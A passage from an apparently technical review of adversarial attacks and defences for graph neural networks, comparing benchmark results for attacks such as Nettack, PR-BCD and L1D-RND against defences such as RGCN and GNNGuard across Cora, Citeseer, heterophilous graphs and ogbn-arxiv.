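The list $u$ determines how much to change each node and depends only on the degrees $d_i$, which count each node's edge to itself. The direction $w_1$ determines which features to change and depends only on the model's weights. The attacker therefore needs the weights of the victim or a surrogate, but no gradients. A targeted version that changed five features per target misled a GCN on 23.0% of targets in Cora, compared with 19.5% for Nettack restricted to features. It took 5 milliseconds per target, compared with 352 for Nettack.

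How well the attack transfers to other models depends on the data. On two graphs with continuous features, Mafi and colleagues found that it lowered the accuracy of four other kinds of graph neural network about as much as it did for the GCN it was computed on. On graphs with binary features, the other networks lost only 21% to 69% as much accuracy as the GCN. These main experiments did not include RGCN or Pro-GNN, and Mafi and colleagues leave edge changes as an open problem, so their results do not show how either defence would fare.

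## How much do the results depend on tuning, target nodes and the graph?

Changing the test set-up can affect the success rate as much as changing the attack. In Ngo and colleagues' benchmark, the six optimised attacks misled a GCN on 26% to 32% of Cora targets with one edge changed and no retraining, a spread of about six percentage points. Tuning the models or choosing different target nodes shifts the success rates by a similar amount on average, and sometimes by far more.

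### Tuned and untuned models

Ngo and colleagues used 354,501 of their 453,461 training runs for model selection. To measure its effect, they also attacked untuned versions of four undefended models (GCN, GIN, GraphSAGE and PNA). Tuning changed the misclassification rate by between −16.40 and +19.07 percentage points, with an average absolute change of 5.19 points.

Tuned models were generally easier to mislead on Cora and Citeseer, but on PubMed they were sometimes harder to mislead, especially GraphSAGE. L1D-RND, the simple attack that links its targets to hubs, did worse against tuned models. Its misclassification rate against GIN and GraphSAGE fell by 9.15 points on average, and its average rank among the seven attacks dropped by 2.74 places. Testing only untuned models may therefore make this attack look stronger than it is.

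Part of the reason may be that Ngo and colleagues tuned the surrogates as well as the victims. A better surrogate can help an optimised attack, but not L1D-RND, which doesn't use one.

This comparison doesn't show that tuning has the same effect on defended models. L1D-RND's largest gain over random edits was against GRAND, which Ngo and colleagues had tuned, so a lack of tuning can't explain it.

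### Tuning for accuracy or for robustness

Models are selected for their accuracy on the clean graph, which contains no attack, so selection can favour settings that weaken the defence. Lei, Yi and colleagues (2025) describe this problem in *Robustness in Text-Attributed Graph Learning*, using GNNGuard, which ignores edges between nodes whose similarity is below a threshold. A low threshold tends to do well in validation because it keeps more genuine edges, but it also keeps more of the edges an attacker has added.

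The modified version, Guardual, uses a lower threshold in training than in testing. For training, it gives 70% weight to keeping edges within classes and 30% to removing edges between them. For testing, it weights the two goals equally. On Cora, this gives thresholds of 0.25 for training and 0.50 for testing. On Photo, a network of photography products, Guardual was 73.8% accurate under attack, compared with 63.0% for GNNGuard.

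RGCN has a similar problem. Ngo and colleagues tried 324 configurations of it, but they varied only general classifier settings, such as layer size and learning rate, and did not tune the defence. They fixed $\gamma$, which appears to control how strongly RGCN penalises uncertainty, at 0.5 on every graph. At that value, a neighbour with a variance of 2 keeps a weight of 0.37, compared with 0.14 when $\gamma = 1$.

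Mujkanovic and colleagues instead tuned for robustness. This gives a defence a better chance, but the comparison is fair only if the undefended GCN is tuned the same way, as it was in their study. Suppose tuning raises a defence's accuracy under attack from 70% to 74%, and would raise a GCN's from 68% to 73%. The tuned defence leads the untuned GCN by six points, but it would lead a tuned GCN by only one.

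Using validation data can also protect a model from poisoning. Lei and colleagues trained GCNs with and without validation on graphs poisoned by Metattack and HeuristicAttack. HeuristicAttack is a simple attack based on DICE that favours edges to training nodes and nodes with few neighbours. The table shows percentage accuracy.

| Graph | Validation | No attack | HeuristicAttack | Metattack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
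| Cora | No | 82.9 | 61.3 | 75.1 |
| Cora | Yes | 82.9 | 70.3 | 77.9 |
| Citeseer | No | 71.7 | 65.9 | 62.0 |
| Citeseer | Yes | 71.7 | 70.6 | 68.8 |

Validation reduced the damage in all four cases, by up to 9 points, probably because validation accuracy falls when the model starts to learn from the planted edges, so the defender can keep earlier weights. The simple attack did more damage than Metattack on Cora, with or without validation, but less on Citeseer.

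### Nodes with many neighbours

Well-connected nodes are much harder to attack successfully when the attacker may change only a few edges. The table gives average misclassification rates for Nettack, FGA and PR-BCD against the four undefended models, without retraining. Ngo and colleagues allowed at most five edge changes per target.

| Target's degree | Cora | Citeseer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 84% |
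| 3 | 79% | 71% |
| 5 | 61% | 47% |
| 7 | 50% | 31% |
| 10 | 31% | 35% |
| 12 | 47% | 19% |
| 14 | 6% | 0% |

The decline is uneven above about degree 8. In Cora, the standard deviation at degree 12 is 41 points, probably because few nodes in these sparse graphs have that many neighbours.

These results don't mean that well-connected nodes are safe. In the earlier averaging model, the target has a value of 0.2, its genuine neighbours have a value of 1 and planted neighbours have a value of −2. To mislead the model about a target with $n$ neighbours, the attacker must plant $k$ edges such that

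$$0.2 + n - 2k < 0, \qquad \text{or} \qquad k > \frac{n + 0.2}{2}$$

The number of edges needed is therefore a little over half the target's degree. With a fixed budget of five edges, the attack works on every target with up to nine neighbours and on none with more. With a budget equal to the target's degree, it works on every target.

Mujkanovic and colleagues did set budgets in proportion to degree, and their attacks succeeded on nearly every target within the largest budget. The two studies are therefore compatible, because misleading a model about a well-connected node takes more edges but not necessarily a larger share of the node's edges. A fixed budget makes sense if each fake link costs the attacker money, and a proportional one if the main risk is that someone notices an unusual change.

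### How researchers choose their targets

Because degree matters so much under a fixed budget, the choice of targets can change the results considerably. Ngo and colleagues used 50 targets per run, 10 each with the highest degree, lowest degree, largest margin and smallest margin, plus 10 chosen at random. Choosing targets partly by degree lowered misclassification rates by 9.8 points on average. The drop was about 7 points on Cora, 7.5 on Citeseer and 15 on PubMed. For PR-BCD against a GCN on PubMed, with a budget of three edges, it was 26 points.

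Ngo and colleagues criticise the usual way of choosing target nodes, which Zügner and colleagues introduced with Nettack. It selects some targets by margin and others at random, so it includes few well-connected nodes. This mattered less in the original Nettack tests, because the number of changes allowed was the target's degree plus two. The bias becomes serious when a study selects targets this way but allows only a few edge changes per target.

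The evaluations of RGCN and Pro-GNN had the opposite bias. Both tested Nettack on nodes with more than ten neighbours and allowed direct attacks to change at most five edges. It is hard to make even an undefended model misclassify such nodes. Comparing models on the same targets is still fair, but high accuracy in these tests is weak evidence of robustness on ordinary nodes in Cora or Citeseer, which have only three or four neighbours.

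### RGCN on heterophilous graphs

RGCN performs better relative to a GCN on the two heterophilous graphs, Squirrel and Chameleon, than on the citation networks. The table shows Ngo and colleagues' misclassification rates, in per cent, averaged over all seven attacks with a budget of one edge. Lower rates mean a more robust model.

| Graph | GCN, evasion | RGCN, evasion | GCN, poisoning | RGCN, poisoning |
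|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 26.7 | 26.8 | 29.4 | 30.2 |
| Citeseer | 25.4 | 22.0 | 29.9 | 27.2 |
| PubMed | 30.6 | 31.4 | 30.3 | 31.2 |
| Squirrel | 38.9 | 26.3 | 41.6 | 33.7 |
| Chameleon | 36.9 | 25.0 | 43.8 | 31.6 |

The two models are nearly equal on the citation networks, though RGCN has a small lead on Citeseer. On the heterophilous graphs, RGCN's rate is 8 to 13 points lower.

This lead may come partly from the choice of surrogate. FGA and PR-BCD, which did the most damage to the GCN on these graphs, both used a GCN surrogate. Platonov and colleagues also found duplicate nodes in both graphs, which make the results less reliable.

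### L1D-RND on heterophilous graphs

L1D-RND came last against a GCN on the citation networks, but it was one of the strongest attacks on the heterophilous graphs. Its average rank against undefended models on those graphs was 2.33, close to the 1.92 of FGA, the best of the seven attacks. With three edges on Squirrel and no retraining, L1D-RND misled a GCN on 73% of targets, more than any other attack, while Nettack misled it on only 1%.

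With one edge, L1D-RND misled the GCN on an average of 25% of targets on Squirrel, but the standard deviation between runs was 33 points. If the algorithm had chosen the type of edit at random for each of the 50 targets separately, chance would account for a standard deviation of only about 6 points. The figures would fit a pattern in which about a third of the runs misled the GCN on some 70% of targets and the rest on almost none. This could happen if every target in a run received the same type of edit, and if adding a hub was very effective while removing an edge was not. Ngo and colleagues do not report this explanation, which is inferred from the averages.

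Nettack also changes a target's list of neighbours, yet with one edge it misled the GCN on only 2% of Squirrel targets. Disturbing the shortcut that duplicate nodes make possible is therefore not enough to mislead the GCN.

The kind of neighbour probably matters more. A typical node in Squirrel has about 80 neighbours, so adding one with few links may make little difference, while a hub passes on features from a large part of the graph. The effect would be stronger if tuning selected a version of the GCN that sums neighbours' values instead of averaging them.

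### Why a misclassification rate of zero can be meaningless

Several defences had much lower misclassification rates on heterophilous graphs than on homophilous ones. With a one-edge attack and no retraining, the rate dropped from 19.1% to 3.3% for GRAND and from 18.6% to 1.5% for RUNG. One passage in the benchmark describes these lower rates as failures of the defences, although by the benchmark's own definition a lower rate means a less successful attack.

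A low rate doesn't prove that a defence is useful, however. On Chameleon, GNNGuard had a rate of exactly zero against every attack at every budget. It had removed all the edges in the graph, so adding or deleting edges could not change its predictions. Linked articles were evidently too dissimilar for it to keep the edges between them.

A model that assigned every article to the same class would also score zero, despite being useless as a classifier, because the rate counts only targets that it classified correctly before the attack. Researchers should therefore judge a model that ignores edges by its accuracy, which Mujkanovic and colleagues used as the basis for their robustness score for global attacks.

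GNNGuard did not remove all the edges in Squirrel, where a one-edge attack caused it to misclassify 31.4% of targets on average. But the benchmark lists the same average and standard deviation with and without retraining, probably because of a copying error.

### The large graph, ogbn-arxiv

Only three attacks and two undefended models completed the benchmark's tests on ogbn-arxiv within the 120-hour limit. Ngo and colleagues used a single split of the data. The table gives misclassification rates without retraining.

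| Attack | GCN, one edge | GCN, five edges | GraphSAGE, one edge | GraphSAGE, five edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1D-RND | 16.0% | 36.7% | 16.7% | 34.7% |
| PR-BCD | 23.3% | 39.3% | 20.7% | 28.0% |
| SGA | 36.7% | 58.7% | 40.7% | 71.3% |

With five edge changes, L1D-RND was nearly as effective as PR-BCD against the GCN, but SGA was much more effective than both. Retraining made little difference, as expected when an attack changes at most five of more than a million edges.

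Geisler and colleagues had ranked the two optimised attacks in the opposite order on the same graph, but their PR-BCD attacked the victim model directly and their budget grew with the target's degree. How two attacks rank can therefore depend on what the attacker knows and how the study sets the budget.

Lei and colleagues tested RGCN on ogbn-arxiv, where the benchmark tested no defended model. They changed 20% of the edges after training, using an attack computed on a GCN. With word-count features, the GCN's accuracy fell from 71.4% to 32.9% and RGCN's from 68.2% to 41.7%. RGCN was about 3 points less accurate than the GCN on the clean graph but about 9 points more accurate under attack. This was a transfer attack, so RGCN may have benefited from the choice of surrogate here too.

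### Replacing word counts with modern text features

Most earlier tests used simple features, such as which words occur in a paper. Lei and colleagues repeated such tests with features from MiniLM and RoBERTa, two language models that turn a text into a list of numbers reflecting its meaning.

For evasion on Cora, they used PGD to change 20% of the edges. For poisoning, they used HeuristicAttack to change 30% of the edges, though the captions of their result tables give 20%. They computed the PGD attack on a GCN with word-count features, even when the victim model used other features. The table shows percentage accuracy on Cora.

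| Attack | Model | Word counts | MiniLM | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | GCN | 66.1 | 72.4 | 73.3 |
| Evasion | RGCN | 70.0 | 73.3 | 73.5 |
| Evasion | GNNGuard | 67.2 | 82.8 | 83.6 |
| Poisoning | GCN | 64.6 | 71.8 | 69.6 |
| Poisoning | RGCN | 59.9 | 71.3 | 66.4 |
| Poisoning | GNNGuard | 65.7 | 80.1 | 79.9 |
| Poisoning | Pro-GNN | 76.6 | 83.2 | 83.6 |

Better features helped GNNGuard most, because they make it easier to tell edges within a class from edges between classes. RGCN doesn't compare the two nodes an edge connects, so it can't use this information in the same way. In the evasion test, RGCN's lead over the GCN shrank from 3.9 points with word counts to 0.2 with RoBERTa. Under poisoning, RGCN was less accurate than the GCN with each of the three kinds of features.

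Pro-GNN was the most accurate of these models under poisoning, but its results with MiniLM and RoBERTa are doubtful because they exactly match its results on the clean graph, including the standard deviations. Either Pro-GNN's predictions had stopped depending on the edges it received, or the figures contain an error. The result with word counts is more credible. Pro-GNN's accuracy fell from 77.8% to 76.6%, while the GCN's fell from 83.2% to 64.6%. Pro-GNN did better here against a simple attack than in Jia and colleagues' test with DICE, where it was no more accurate than a GCN on Cora. Lei and colleagues also tested Pro-GNN on Citeseer, but the attack there did not lower the accuracy of the GCN with word counts, so that test shows little about the defence.

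Modern features alone do not make a GCN robust. The accuracy of a GCN with MiniLM features fell to 63.0% on Cora when the attacker's surrogate also used MiniLM, and to 72.4% when the surrogate used word counts. On Citeseer it fell to 47.1% and 61.3% respectively. Much of the apparent protection came from the mismatch between the attacker's features and the victim's. GNNGuard also became more vulnerable when Lei and colleagues restricted PGD to edges whose similarity was close to GNNGuard's threshold.

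### RGCN and changes to the text

RGCN did much better when the attacker changed the text instead of the edges. Lei and colleagues attacked 40% of the test nodes with TextFooler, which replaces individual words while trying to preserve the meaning. They computed the attack on a GCN with MiniLM features. On Cora, the GCN's accuracy under attack was 57.3% and RGCN's was 76.3%. RGCN was the most accurate of nine models on all three citation networks, though not on a network of Wikipedia articles about computer science.

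This fits RGCN's design, because altered text can directly change a node's first-layer variance, unlike a planted edge. But the attack was again made for a GCN, so an attack made for RGCN might do more damage.

RGCN also did poorly without an attack when Lei and colleagues used features from Mistral-7B, a larger language model. Its accuracy was 58.6% on Cora and 5.9% on ogbn-arxiv, compared with 86.8% and 74.2% for a GCN. The scale of the features may be the cause. If they produce large variances, the attention weights $\exp(-\gamma\sigma^2)$ become tiny for every node, and almost no information gets through. With $\gamma = 1$, a variance of 20 gives a weight of about two billionths. A smaller $\gamma$ or rescaled features might prevent this, but Lei and colleagues did not tune any settings specific to RGCN.
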